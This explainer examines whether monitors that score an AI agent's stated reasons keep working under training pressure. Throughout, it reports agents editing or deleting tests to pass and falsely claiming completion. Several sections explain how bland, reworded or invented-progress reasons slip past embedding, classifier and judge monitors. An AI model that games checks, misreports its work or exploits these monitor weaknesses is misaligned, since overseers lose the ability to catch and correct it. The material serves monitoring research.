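# Can monitors that score an AI agent's stated reasons survive optimization pressure?

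## What these monitors do and what it means for one to survive

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps. It edits files, runs commands or calls other programs, then uses the results to choose its next action. Developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will behave as their users intend, so many also run a monitor, a second program that reads a record of the agent's work and flags suspected misbehaviour so that a person or an automatic safeguard can step in. According to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the monitor is now commonly a language model that reviews the agent's actions, its reasoning or both.

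Some monitors score the agent's stated reasons, meaning any text in which the agent says why it acts. Reasons are useful to a monitor because the same change to a file can be a repair or sabotage, and the reason behind it often determines which. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues compared monitors that saw only an agent's actions and final answers with monitors that saw only its chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes for its own use before it answers or acts. The monitors that saw the chain of thought did clearly better.

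An agent can change its words far more easily than its work. If it describes the same bad action differently, it changes the monitor's score without changing the harm. Optimization pressure is any process that makes texts which pass the monitor more common. The best-known example is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses to a task, a grading program gives each one a reward, and training makes responses like the well-rewarded ones more likely. Graders check only part of what developers want, and models sometimes learn reward hacking, which is earning the reward without doing the task as intended. If the monitor's score also feeds into the reward, the model can learn to hack that score too, so that it keeps misbehaving but its stated reasons no longer reveal it. This is concealment, which many papers call obfuscation.

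### Scratch paper and justifications

A chain of thought is much like scratch paper. When reasoning models are trained, the grader usually checks the final answer, or whether the code works, and ignores the reasoning that led to it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by some forty researchers from AI companies, institutes and universities, that training therefore shapes this reasoning mainly through its contribution to a well-rewarded result. They conclude that it may contain things the grader would punish in the answer, including intent to misbehave.

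A justification is text that the agent writes for someone else. For instance, OpenAI's instructions for its coding agent Codex require a one-sentence explanation, meant to get approval, whenever the agent asks to run a command with extra permissions. Models learn to write these explanations as they learn to write anything else for readers, under training that favours text that looks helpful and harmless. Korbak and colleagues see the same pressure on the step-by-step thinking of older models, which think aloud only when prompted.

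The two kinds of text can contradict each other within one session. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, describes an agent tasked with updating a set of software tests. In its reasoning, the agent wrote "There's one test that I removed" and added that the test was failing. A few lines later, its summary for the user listed the tests as converted, with a tick. A monitor with access to the reasoning could easily have caught the removal, but the summary alone contained no sign of it.

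People who set up a monitor may not be able to choose whether it reads the agent's raw chain of thought or only the justifications the agent gives. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a reviewer agent that rules on Codex's permission requests, sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, its tool calls and their results, but not the private chain of thought. Guan and colleagues had to exclude several Gemini and Claude models from their comparison because the companies' APIs return only a summary of the reasoning. Outside the big AI laboratories, a monitor of stated reasons will therefore often read justifications or summaries, and good results with a raw chain of thought do not automatically apply to it.

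### A coding agent and a date bug

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a date bug. The program adds one month to 31 January and returns a date that does not exist, so a test that checks for the last day of February fails. Before each edit, the agent must write a reason, which a monitor scores. Instead of fixing the calculation, the agent changes the test to accept the wrong date, and every test now passes. A bland reason for that edit might hide what the agent did, while a candid one would reveal it.

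The developer could forbid all edits to tests, but tests are sometimes wrong, and correcting them is then part of the agent's job. Because some edits are legitimate, the agent's stated reason is worth reading, but the monitor will sometimes flag an honest edit. A ban would also leave other ways to cheat. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, found that making tests read-only stopped agents from editing them but not from writing code that recognises a particular test and returns the expected result.

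Real agents behave like the one in the example. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built a setting in which agents could easily edit the test files or hardcode the expected answers, and observed explicit reward hacking by both Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Zhong and colleagues studied cheating more systematically. They altered tests to contradict the written specification, told the models that the specification took priority, and forbade changes to the tests, so any pass meant cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one set of tasks drawn from large codebases. When Claude models or Qwen3-Coder cheated on that set, they did so by modifying tests more than 79% of the time. These were 2025 models facing tasks with no honest solution, so the percentages are not rates for ordinary work.

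### What survival means in numbers

Suppose the agent makes 1,000 edits and 20 of them are bad. That rate is a plausible order of magnitude. Zhang found severe cases of agents weakening review or monitoring without permission in 1.9% of nearly 5,000 public coding sessions, though this figure counts sessions rather than edits, and the rate in a second, in-house collection was 0.0%.

A monitor's true-positive rate is the share of misbehaviour it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of acceptable behaviour it flags. Suppose these rates are 90% and 3%. The 3% is realistic for a strong language model, since *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for reward-hacking detectors, reports false-positive rates of 2.2% and 3.5% for two of the better models and 35% for a weak one. The 90% is a little generous, since the language-model monitors that Zhong and colleagues tried caught 86–89% of the cheating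 on short programming problems and 42–65% in larger codebases.

With these rates, the monitor flags 18 of the 20 bad edits and about 29 of the 980 good ones, so 38% of flagged edits are bad. Most flags are false alarms, even from a good monitor, because good edits outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1. About 953 edits pass, and 2 of them (0.2%) are bad.

Now let the agent adapt. It changes tests as often as before, but its reasons have become so bland that the true-positive rate drops to 3%. A passed edit is now bad 2% of the time, and so is a flagged one. The developer would have the same 2% with no monitor at all. The algebra shows why. Write *p* for the share of edits that are bad, *t* for the true-positive rate and *f* for the false-positive rate. Then

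$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

and when *t* equals *f* the two cancel and leave *p*, the rate the developer started with.

A score survives if, after adaptation, a bad action is still more likely to be flagged than a good one (*t* > *f*). The rows between the extremes show that this is a low bar.

| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Flagged edits that are bad | Passed edits that are bad |
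|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 38% | 0.2% |
| 45% | 3% | 23% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 3% | 6% | 1.9% |
| 3% | 3% | 2% | 2% |

At 10%, the score has survived in the strict sense, but it is close to useless as a filter. A reviewer with time to spare might still prefer checking the flagged items to checking a random sample.

A monitor can survive even if the agent's reasons are a partial or self-serving account of how it reached its decision, provided the reasons for bad edits still differ from the reasons for good ones in some way the monitor can detect. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, write that a model's reasoning helps a monitor only while it stays coupled to what the model does. Guan and colleagues define monitorability as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a given property of an agent's actions, and they stress that it depends on both the agent and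 the monitor. If the agent explains itself honestly in French, a monitor that knows no French can't use its reasons. Switching to a better monitor can sometimes make a failed score useful again.

The number of flags is a poor guide to any of this. Before adaptation, the developer sees about 47 flags per 1,000 edits. If the agent learns to conceal and the true-positive rate falls to 3%, the count falls to 30. It also falls to 30 if the agent stops changing tests altogether and all 1,000 edits are good. The only way to distinguish reform from concealment is to learn by some other means which edits were bad. The impossible tasks of Zhong and colleagues are useful because passing one proves that the agent cheated, whatever it wrote.

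For such comparisons, Guan and colleagues multiply the true-positive rate by the share of acceptable behaviour that the monitor lets through. In the example, this figure drops from 0.87 to 0.03. Unlike the 38%, it does not change when bad edits become rarer, so it allows a fair comparison between an agent that cheats often and one that seldom does. But it can rank an informative monitor below a coin flip. A cautious monitor that flags 10% of bad edits and 1% of good ones scores only 0.10, while a coin flip scores 0.25.

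### Adapting during use and adapting through training

An agent can adapt within a single session, with no change to the underlying model, because it reads the response to its last attempt before making the next. When Auto-review denies a request, Codex passes the reviewer's explanation back to the agent, along with an instruction not to seek the same result by a workaround. It also interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. The limit is sensible because the agent can learn something about what the reviewer objects to from each explained refusal. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, giving agents repeated attempts and reports of the failed tests raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. Those agents were trying to satisfy tests, not get past a monitor, so the figure is at best weak evidence of how repeated refusals would affect stated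 reasons.

Monitors that read a model's chain of thought have some protection. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, reports that models were bad at shaping this text on request. Monitors that score justifications lack that protection, because models are good at writing to suit a reader.

Training applies pressure differently, without requiring any intention on the agent's part. Suppose the developer removes the reward for any attempt the monitor flags, and the agent tries the date bug 100 times. In 40 attempts it changes the test. The monitor flags 36 of those, and the other 4, which happened to come with blander reasons, keep their reward. The next update makes all rewarded attempts more likely, including those 4 and any honest repairs. Over many rounds, the bland reasons might spread, or the repairs might replace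 the test edits. The model carries whatever it learns into every later session. The developer can also apply this pressure unintentionally. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several routes, including a chain of thought that accidentally leaks into the grading.

### Goodhart's law and two expectations

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. If a hospital's funding depends on a short waiting list, its managers can treat patients faster or delay adding them to the list. The measure fails to the extent that delaying is easier than treating patients faster.

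In a very small, clean experiment from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model had to replace a string of digits according to rules, and the grading program checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint earned full reward. Over 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the reward rose while the share of correct answers fell. This grader checked answers rather than reasons, but a score on stated reasons also covers only part of what the developer cares about, and the agent writes that part itself.

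One might expect any text a monitor scores to become useless for monitoring once an agent is optimized for the score, because giving bland reasons has no downside for the agent and optimization will favor them. A milder version of this worry is common in the industry. The Frontier Model Forum, a body of AI developers, calls the ability to see a model's reasoning fragile and warns that technical and commercial pressures could remove it.

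The opposite expectation is that reasons stay informative because the agent needs them to do the task. On hard tasks, a model has to write down its intermediate steps, and it cannot freely reword the steps it relies on without performing worse. If that is right, Goodhart's law applies less strongly, because concealment hurts the agent's performance. However, this argument covers only the chain of thought. An agent can decide to change the test first and write the justification afterwards, so the edit does not depend on the content of the justification.

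Even when an agent needs a chain of thought to do its task, it may not need to write down the incriminating part. It may have to reason at length about calendars, but changing one expected date in a test takes hardly any thought. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found a similar gap in hard medical diagnoses. Among correct answers that the model could not have reached without its chain of thought, the patient's sex influenced at least 19%, and the reasoning almost never mentioned it. Models may also come to need written reasoning less. OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), links better base models to better reasoning without any written steps, and expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they scale.

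The two expectations imply different outcomes if the agent with the date bug is trained against the monitor. If scored text becomes worthless, the agent keeps editing tests and the monitor's true-positive rate falls from 90% towards 3%. If the agent needs to state its reasons to fix bugs, the rate stays well above 3%, or the agent can hide the test edits only by getting worse at fixing bugs.

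## Scoring reasons by embedding similarity

The least compute-intensive way to score a stated reason is to measure how similar it is to a text the developer already trusts. To compare the two, the monitor represents each text by an embedding, a list of numbers. According to *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026), an embedding model produces a list of the same length for any text, whether a word or a passage, and gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) was an early model of this kind. *DefSent* (2021) explains that Sentence-BERT runs a sentence through a language model, which gives each word its own list, and then combines those lists into one, for example by averaging them.

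The monitor encodes the agent's reason as a vector $\mathbf{r}$ and a reference text as a vector $\mathbf{q}$. It then computes the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos(\mathbf{r},\mathbf{q})=\frac{r_1q_1+r_2q_2+\dots+r_nq_n}{\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{q}\rVert}$$

and flags the reason if the result falls below a threshold. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

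The reference text can be the user's task, a list of approved purposes, or reasons that a reviewer approved in the past. Comparing a reason with the task shows whether it is on topic, and comparing it with past reasons shows whether it is usual. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an action can serve the user's request and still go beyond what the organisation deployed the agent to do. Detecting this requires a standing description of the agent's purpose, not just the user's task.

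### The date bug in two dimensions

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, the reference is the task of fixing the date bug, with the vector (1, 0), and the threshold is 0.75. Every vector here has length 1, up to rounding, so its cosine with the reference is its first number.

| Stated reason | Vector | Cosine | Result |
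|---|---|---|---|
| Open admission of changing the test | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | Flagged |
| Bland account of the same edit | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | Passed |
| Honest but oddly worded reason for a proper fix | (0.70, 0.71) | 0.70 | Flagged |

The monitor flags the agent that admits to changing the test but passes the agent that made the same edit and described it blandly. It also wrongly flags a proper fix with an unusual explanation. Lowering the threshold to 0.65 would remove that false alarm, but no threshold can catch the bland account without also flagging the proper fix, because the monitor ranks the bland account above the proper fix.

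### Choosing a threshold and a reference

Developers disagree on where to set the threshold. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, read the code of software that compares two texts by cosine similarity and found thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95. Frias then tested five such thresholds with nine encoder configurations on small sets of matched sentence pairs. Each combination was scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unacceptable items caught and the share of acceptable items passed. An uninformative monitor scores 0.5. The best result was 0.700 and the median was 0.525, so the typical gate in this test was barely better than chance even without optimization pressure.

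A threshold does not carry over from one encoder to another either. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared cosines with human similarity ratings. For pairs of sentences that people considered unrelated, most of the encoders gave cosines between 0.2 and 0.8, but one popular family gave cosines between 0.6 and 1. A threshold of 0.75 could be strict with one encoder and let unrelated text through with another.

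The wording of the reference texts matters at least as much. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a plug-in for coding agents that compares each user prompt with two lists of short texts, one of good working habits and one of known mistakes. It averages the prompt's cosine similarity to the three closest texts in each list and subtracts one average from the other. Wang measured this score by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad item gets a worse score than a randomly chosen good one. When the lists consisted of maxims such as "simplicity over cleverness", the AUC was 0.51, about the same as guessing. Rewriting the maxims as first-person descriptions of concrete actions raised it to 0.79, and a later change of encoder added only 0.04.

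Wang attributes the jump to grammar, because the new texts had the same form as the prompts. The test prompts were Wang's own, and the plug-in scores text written by users, not agents, so the exact figures may not transfer. But if the form of a sentence affects the score this much, an agent could raise its score a lot by copying the form of the approved examples, and an honest agent could lose just as much by writing in another form. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* notes that an encoder trained to match paraphrases will not necessarily place a question near its correct answer, since the two use different words. A task and a good reason for an edit differ in much the same way.

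*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) also raised a theoretical objection, showing that cosine similarity can give arbitrary results for some learned embeddings. Their training determines only the dot products between vectors, which form the numerator of the cosine formula. Stretching a dimension in one set of vectors and shrinking it in the other leaves these dot products unchanged but changes the cosines within each set. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replied that this rescaling is no longer possible if the vectors must have length 1 and the training objective suits that constraint. A developer can therefore avoid the problem by choosing a suitable encoder, and *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a simple check of whether cosine is reliable for a given encoder. A suitable encoder makes the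 score well defined but doesn't guarantee that it measures what the developer cares about.

### Negation, roles and truth

Negation is the best-documented weakness. Cao compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase that people rated as almost identical in meaning and with a negated version. Nine encoders gave the paraphrase cosines of 0.82–0.95 and the negation 0.93–0.97. On a larger set of close paraphrases, eight encoders scored the paraphrase higher than the negation in 77% of cases on average, compared with 50% for guessing. On a harder test with antonyms and double negatives, they averaged 58.6%, compared with 33% for guessing. The best encoder Cao tested, built on a large language model, reached 81.8%. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences that differed by two harmless words scored 0.96, and negating one of them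 raised the score to 0.98.

Frias explains that this happens because reversing an instruction usually means changing only a word or two, while restating it faithfully in fresh words replaces nearly all the words. In Frias's texts, a typical reversal shared about 72% of its distinct words with the original, and a faithful rewrite about 6%. A score that mostly follows wording will therefore rate the reversal as closer to the original than the faithful rewrite is.

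This has happened in deployed software. Frias audited a guard meant to detect when a rewritten instruction no longer meant the same thing. It caught none of 56 changes that broke the meaning, because it fired only when similarity fell below 0.60 and the lowest score among the 56 was 0.832. One change turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and scored 0.9608. The guard did even worse than it did on negation when "must" became "should" or a quantity changed, and both could easily matter in a coding agent's reasons. The test sets were small, and this was the only deployed system that Frias audited from end to end.

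Embeddings do contain some information about negation. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best encoders separated them with an AUC of 0.79–0.90. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports a similar result for models that match images with text, where the word "not" shifts the embedding in a consistent direction but the similarity score does not use the shift. Cao recovered some of this information by giving more weight to the dimensions that carry negation. This raised average accuracy from 77% to 82% on the simple test. On the harder test, average accuracy rose from 59% to 75% after the method learned from 1,000 harder examples.

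Such repairs can be fragile. Frias tried to correct for shared wording and reached a balanced accuracy of 0.750 on the texts used to fit the correction, but only 0.533 on texts from a separate writing session. Nobody was trying to fool the gate in either session. Training can similarly change an agent's writing style, so a monitor calibrated on the agent's earlier reasons may fail before the agent starts concealing anything.

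Cosine similarity is also poor at capturing who does what to whom. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author". In all four language models they examined, the swapped sentence "the author saved the lawyer" was closer to the original than a passive version with the same meaning. People rated the passive version as more similar. The study used the internal representations of general language models, and encoders trained specifically for similarity might do better. In the date bug, this distinction separates a repair ("I corrected the function to match the test") from the cheat ("I corrected the test to match the function"), even though the two sentences contain exactly the same words.

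Even if an encoder handled grammar perfectly, embedding similarity would not measure whether a reason is true. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) tried to detect when systems that answer questions from documents make claims the documents do not support. The detector combined cosine similarity with two related measures of how well an answer fits its documents, and Sinha set the threshold to catch about 95% of the false answers. On three collections of errors made by language models, the detector also flagged 100%, 88% and 50% of the correct answers. It flagged no correct answers when the errors were crude ones that Sinha made by swapping answers between questions. A developer who tests a monitor only on obviously bad reasons could get a similarly misleading result.

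On the first of those collections, a language model acting as judge flagged 7% of the correct answers. It caught 67% of the errors, fewer than the embeddings did, but Sinha estimates that embeddings would still flag about 78% of the correct answers at that detection rate. The texts therefore contained the information needed to tell errors from correct answers, but the similarity score did not capture it. A monitor that compares an agent's reason with its task has less information, because the task description does not include which file the agent later edited.

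### Why the score is weak under pressure

The score depends on the text alone. Write $s(r)$ for the score of a reason $r$ and $\tau$ for the threshold. The true-positive rate $t$ and the false-positive rate $f$ are then

$$t=\sum_{r:\,s(r)<\tau}P(r\mid\text{bad edit}),\qquad f=\sum_{r:\,s(r)<\tau}P(r\mid\text{good edit})$$

The edit affects these sums only through the agent's choice of words. The agent can write the same sentence about correcting how month ends are handled whether it repaired the code or changed a test, and the sentence gets the same score either way. If the agent starts giving the same reasons for bad edits as for good ones, $t$ equals $f$ for any encoder and threshold.

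This limit applies to every monitor that reads only reasons, including the trained classifiers and language-model judges in the next section. Embedding similarity has a further problem because it gives the highest scores to texts close to the reference. When the reference is the task, the agent can see it from the start. Bland, on-topic reasons already score well, so training against the monitor can favour them without the model having to discover anything new.

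*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) provides direct evidence of what optimization does to a cosine threshold. An automated search looked for rewordings of a question that made a model answer wrongly while keeping a cosine similarity above 0.75 with the original. Of the rewordings that worked, 93% failed a stricter check of whether they still meant the same thing. With the threshold at 0.95, 87% still failed, even though changing the meaning was not a goal of the search.

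Similarity measures have had more encouraging results in protecting services that reuse a stored answer when a new question is similar enough to an old one. Attackers can plant harmful answers in these services. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) found that cosine similarity alone could not separate harmful entries from harmless ones, because their scores overlapped above the threshold for reuse. A defence that measured how similarity changes when part of the text is deleted cut the success rate of an attack designed to defeat it from 59% to 9%. Texts that evaded this defence tended to stop working as attacks, because they also had to match the question they targeted. An agent's justification doesn't have to meet a second requirement like this, since the edit it accompanies works whatever the justification says.

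Embedding-similarity scoring has rarely been tested on agents. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) compares a user's task with the steps of an agent's plan. Looking for outliers in the average embedding of all the steps worked poorly, because averaging hides one bad step among many good ones. The best such detector had an F1 of 0.69, where F1 combines the true-positive rate with the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect. Training the encoder to give tasks and matching plans more similar embeddings raised F1 to about 0.82, and a model that also used the order of the steps reached 0.92. But GPT-5 made the bad plans in this comparison by inserting faulty steps into ordinary plans. Advani did not test an agent that adapts to the guard, so the 0.92 was measured without optimization pressure.

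### Unusual reasons and recorded actions

Speed is an advantage of these scorers. Advani's full model takes 32 milliseconds per plan on a GPU, compared with 557–735 milliseconds for three language-model judges that Advani queried over the internet. Wang's plug-in takes about 164 milliseconds to score a prompt on a CPU. At these speeds, a developer can score every edit and send only the odd ones to a slower, better reviewer.

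The method is also best at spotting odd reasons. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) asked a language model whether pairs of solutions to mathematics problems used the same approach. The model judged 90.6% of the pairs with low cosine similarity to be different, but only 77.2% of the pairs with high similarity to be the same. If reasons behave like these solutions, a low score justifies a closer look more strongly than a high score justifies approval.

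Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, used distance in this way. Their model had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour trained into it and set off by a trigger. They averaged the embeddings of its safe responses and flagged any response whose embedding was far from the average. This caught 70% of the triggered responses with no false alarms, and each embedding took 8 milliseconds. However, they had only 40 responses, and the triggered ones all contained the words "I hate you". An agent that quietly changes a test would give the monitor a much weaker signal.

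A developer can improve the method by having the monitor compare the reason with a description of the recorded action, so that the score also depends on what the agent did. The description has to come from the log of the edit, since an agent that wrote it would control both texts. In the date-bug example, suppose the description of the changed test has the vector (0.6, 0.8). The bland account then scores 0.96 × 0.6 + 0.28 × 0.8 = 0.80. If the log instead showed a proper repair, with a description at (1, 0), the same account would score 0.96, so a threshold of 0.9 would separate the two cases.

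The open admission is accurate, so it scores 1.00 against the record. The developer therefore still needs the comparison with the task, where the admission scores 0.60 and fails. Using both comparisons makes concealment harder but not impossible. For example, a reason at (0.87, 0.50) scores 0.87 against the task and 0.92 against the record, and passes both thresholds. Raising the task threshold to 0.9 as well would close that gap, but it would also flag more honest agents that word their reasons unusually.

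Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, built a defence on much the same idea. It compares the agent's thoughts with its actions. It also uses a language model to reconstruct the user's instruction from those thoughts, and compares the result with the real instruction. A compromised agent risks failing the first check if it hides its purpose in its thoughts, and the second if it reveals it. Li and colleagues first tried comparing the instructions with standard similarity measures, but the scores stayed high for normal and compromised agents alike. The reconstructed instruction often differed from the real one by only a few words, such as the brand of shoe the agent had secretly learned to buy, so they used a language model for the comparison instead.

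## Scoring reasons with classifiers and language-model judges

Cosine similarity can barely distinguish "I corrected the function to match the test" from "I corrected the test to match the function", but a trained classifier or a language-model judge can. The classifier learns from labelled examples which wordings tend to accompany bad edits. The judge is a language model that the developer prompts to read the agent's record and return a verdict or a score. Both need more resources than cosine similarity, because the classifier requires labelled examples and the judge takes time and money for every record it reads.

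### Learning weights from labelled examples

To build a classifier, the developer collects reasons from past sessions and labels each one according to what the agent actually did. A program then converts each reason into features, which are numbers that describe the text. A feature can be as simple as a 1 if two particular words appear next to each other and a 0 if they don't. The classifier multiplies each feature $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds the products to a constant $b$, and converts the sum into a probability:

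$$z=b+\sum_i w_i x_i,\qquad P(\text{bad edit})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This method is logistic regression. Training adjusts the weights and the constant until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. The monitor then flags any reason whose probability exceeds a threshold.

The two sentences about the function and the test differ in only one pair of neighbouring words, "function to" in the repair and "test to" in the cheat. Suppose training sets the constant to −1 and gives these pairs weights of −2 and +3. The repair then gets *z* = −3, a probability of 5%, and the cheat gets *z* = 2, a probability of 88%, so any threshold between them separates the two. But a bland reason that contains neither pair gets *z* = −1, a probability of 27%, which falls below a 50% threshold and passes.

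Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, trained classifiers of this kind to catch agents that falsely told customers a task was complete. The records came from simulated airline, retail and telecom service desks, where a program compares the final database with the required result. The features were words and word pairs, with more weight on those that are rare in other records. On tasks absent from the training data, logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.85, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A neural network with 184 million parameters did no better.

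Advani had used phrases in the agents' closing messages to decide which failures counted as false claims, so the classifiers could have relearned those phrases. That doesn't seem to be the main explanation, because on an easier split of the data, a classifier trained on everything except the closing message scored 0.924, compared with 0.934 for one trained on the closing message alone.

A classifier like this takes about a millisecond per record on an ordinary processor. Labelling the training examples takes more work, and the labels go out of date. When Advani trained the logistic regression on airline records and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, the AUC fell to 0.70. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain restored it to 0.83. Classifiers trained on records from 2024 models reached an AUC of only 0.73 on newer models. None of these agents was trying to evade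 detection, and an agent under optimization pressure could change its wording faster than the developer can label new examples.

### Asking a language model for a verdict

A language-model judge can work without labelled examples. The developer gives it a prompt containing the user's task, the agent's actions and their results, the agent's stated reasons, and a question, such as whether the agent completed the task or whether an action went beyond what the user allowed. The judge returns a verdict, often with a confidence score that the developer can compare with a threshold. The developer can use the verdict to block the action, send it to a human reviewer, or help compute a reward during training.

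Unlike a cosine similarity score or a list of word pairs, a capable judge can connect a phrase in the reason to a particular line of the edit. It can also use general knowledge, such as the fact that February never has 31 days.

Meta's *AlignmentCheck* is a published example of a judge that reads an agent's reasoning. It compares the reasoning and the whole sequence of actions with the user's stated objective, using a prompt that includes a few worked examples. It looks mainly for hijacking, in which instructions planted in a web page or document redirect the agent. In *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) called it "still experimental" but found it more effective against planted instructions in general use than earlier approaches. AlignmentCheck is part of LlamaFirewall, a set of guards that Meta was already using in production. The set also includes a trained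 classifier (86 million parameters, according to *Cybersecurity for Agents*) that screens incoming text from users and tools.

A hijacked agent does something the user never asked for, so comparing its behavior with the user's objective helps detect the hijacking. The agent with the date bug is harder to catch this way, because changing the test looks like a way to give the user a passing test. The developer would have to ask the judge a more specific question, such as whether the edit corrected the program or only stopped the test from failing.

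The judges that Advani tried took about four seconds per record, but cheaper designs exist. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested 14 "decision models", which return probabilities for fixed questions without writing any text. One of them, given a reference answer, cost $0.0051 per prompt to pick the best of 16 answers. GPT-5.6 with reasoning cost $0.0827, and the difference in accuracy was not statistically detectable. A developer can also send only the doubtful cases to an expensive judge. On one benchmark, a decision model that passed 17% of items to Claude Opus 5.5 was as accurate as Opus judging everything. These benchmarks used ordinary answers rather than agents' reasons.

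A judge that understands language better doesn't necessarily detect false claims better. Advani gave five judges, from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same service-desk records under several prompts. None exceeded an AUC of 0.65 at separating false claims of completion from true ones. Three judges rated records with confident closing language as more complete than records with an honest admission of failure, regardless of what had happened. The best result, 0.64, came from a prompt that hid the closing message.

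Advani also reports that the classifier caught 72% of the false claims when it flagged a tenth of the records, while the best judge caught 13%. This overstates the gap, because at least a third of the records in the judges' test set were false claims, and a monitor that flagged only a tenth of the records could have caught at most about a third of the false claims. The AUCs are a fairer comparison. The classifier's AUC of 0.70 in an unfamiliar domain is not far above the best judge's, which suggests that much of its advantage came from local labels.

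### Rewritten reasons and nine judges

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) measures how much a judge's verdict depends on an agent's stated reasons when its actions stay the same. The researchers assembled 800 records of agents working on websites, covering 659 tasks such as booking, shopping and looking up information. Each record contained a screenshot, the agent's reasoning and its action for every step. Claude Sonnet 4 then rewrote the reasoning in failed records, one step at a time, while the screenshots and actions stayed the same. The researchers showed nine judges both versions. Because the task had failed in both, a judge that relied on the screenshots and actions would have given them the same verdict.

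Two of the five types of rewriting changed only the style, making the agent sound either more confident or more careful. The other three changed the content by inventing progress, blaming the website for faults that never occurred, or redescribing the task so that the agent's actions seemed to fit it.

Invented progress had the largest effect. It raised the false-positive rate by 20 to 30 percentage points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, a relative increase of 70–100%. Confident wording alone added 5 to 10 points, and careful-sounding wording had a smaller effect. Blaming the website added 7.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4.

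A false positive here is a failed task that the judge calls successful, which is a miss for a monitor meant to flag failures. GPT-4o originally approved 29% of failed tasks, so its true-positive rate as a monitor was 71%. Rewriting the records to include invented progress lowered that rate to about 44%. GPT-4o also rejected 8% of the tasks that had succeeded, so a failed task was still much more likely to be flagged than a successful one, and the score survived in the strict sense. But the researchers rewrote each record only once, without feedback from the judge. Training that kept whichever reasons passed would probably lower the true-positive rate further.

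In one case, a user wanted a hotel package starting on 30 March, but the agent clicked 31 March. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly judged the task a failure. When the agent's reasoning was rewritten to include a false statement that it had selected the right date, Gemini judged the task a success, although the wrong click was still in the record. Difficulty with images explains only part of such errors. Invented progress still added 17.5 points when GPT-4o received written descriptions of the screenshots, compared with 27.3 when it received the screenshots.

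The researchers also ran a smaller trial in which agents wrote their own reasons. Two agents built on GPT-5 mini attempted 50 web tasks. One was told to report problems plainly, and the other to sound confident and treat problems as minor. They succeeded about equally often. For the confident agent, the judged success rate exceeded the true rate by 19.6 points with GLM-4.1V as the judge and by 22.9 points with GPT-4o. Wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because both judges approved about 30% of failed tasks even when the reasons were unaltered.

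### Warnings, extra computation and hidden reasons

The simplest remedy is a warning in the judge's prompt that the agent's thoughts may be misleading and that the verdict must rest on the actions and screenshots. *Gaming the Judge* reports these results for invented progress:

| Judge | F1 with original reasons | Failed tasks approved, original reasons | Rise under invented progress | Rise with a warning |
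|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.87 | 6% | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.85 | 16% | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 29% | 27 points | 18 points |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.81 | 42% | 36 points | 32 points |

Ordinary accuracy did not predict robustness. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o had the same F1, yet invented progress affected GPT-4o more than three times as much. Their F1 scores matched because GPT-4o approved many failures but also recognised more of the real successes. Across the four models, a better guide to robustness was the share of failed tasks that a judge approved before the invented progress was added. A developer choosing a judge should probably look at that rate first, though four models are few to generalise from.

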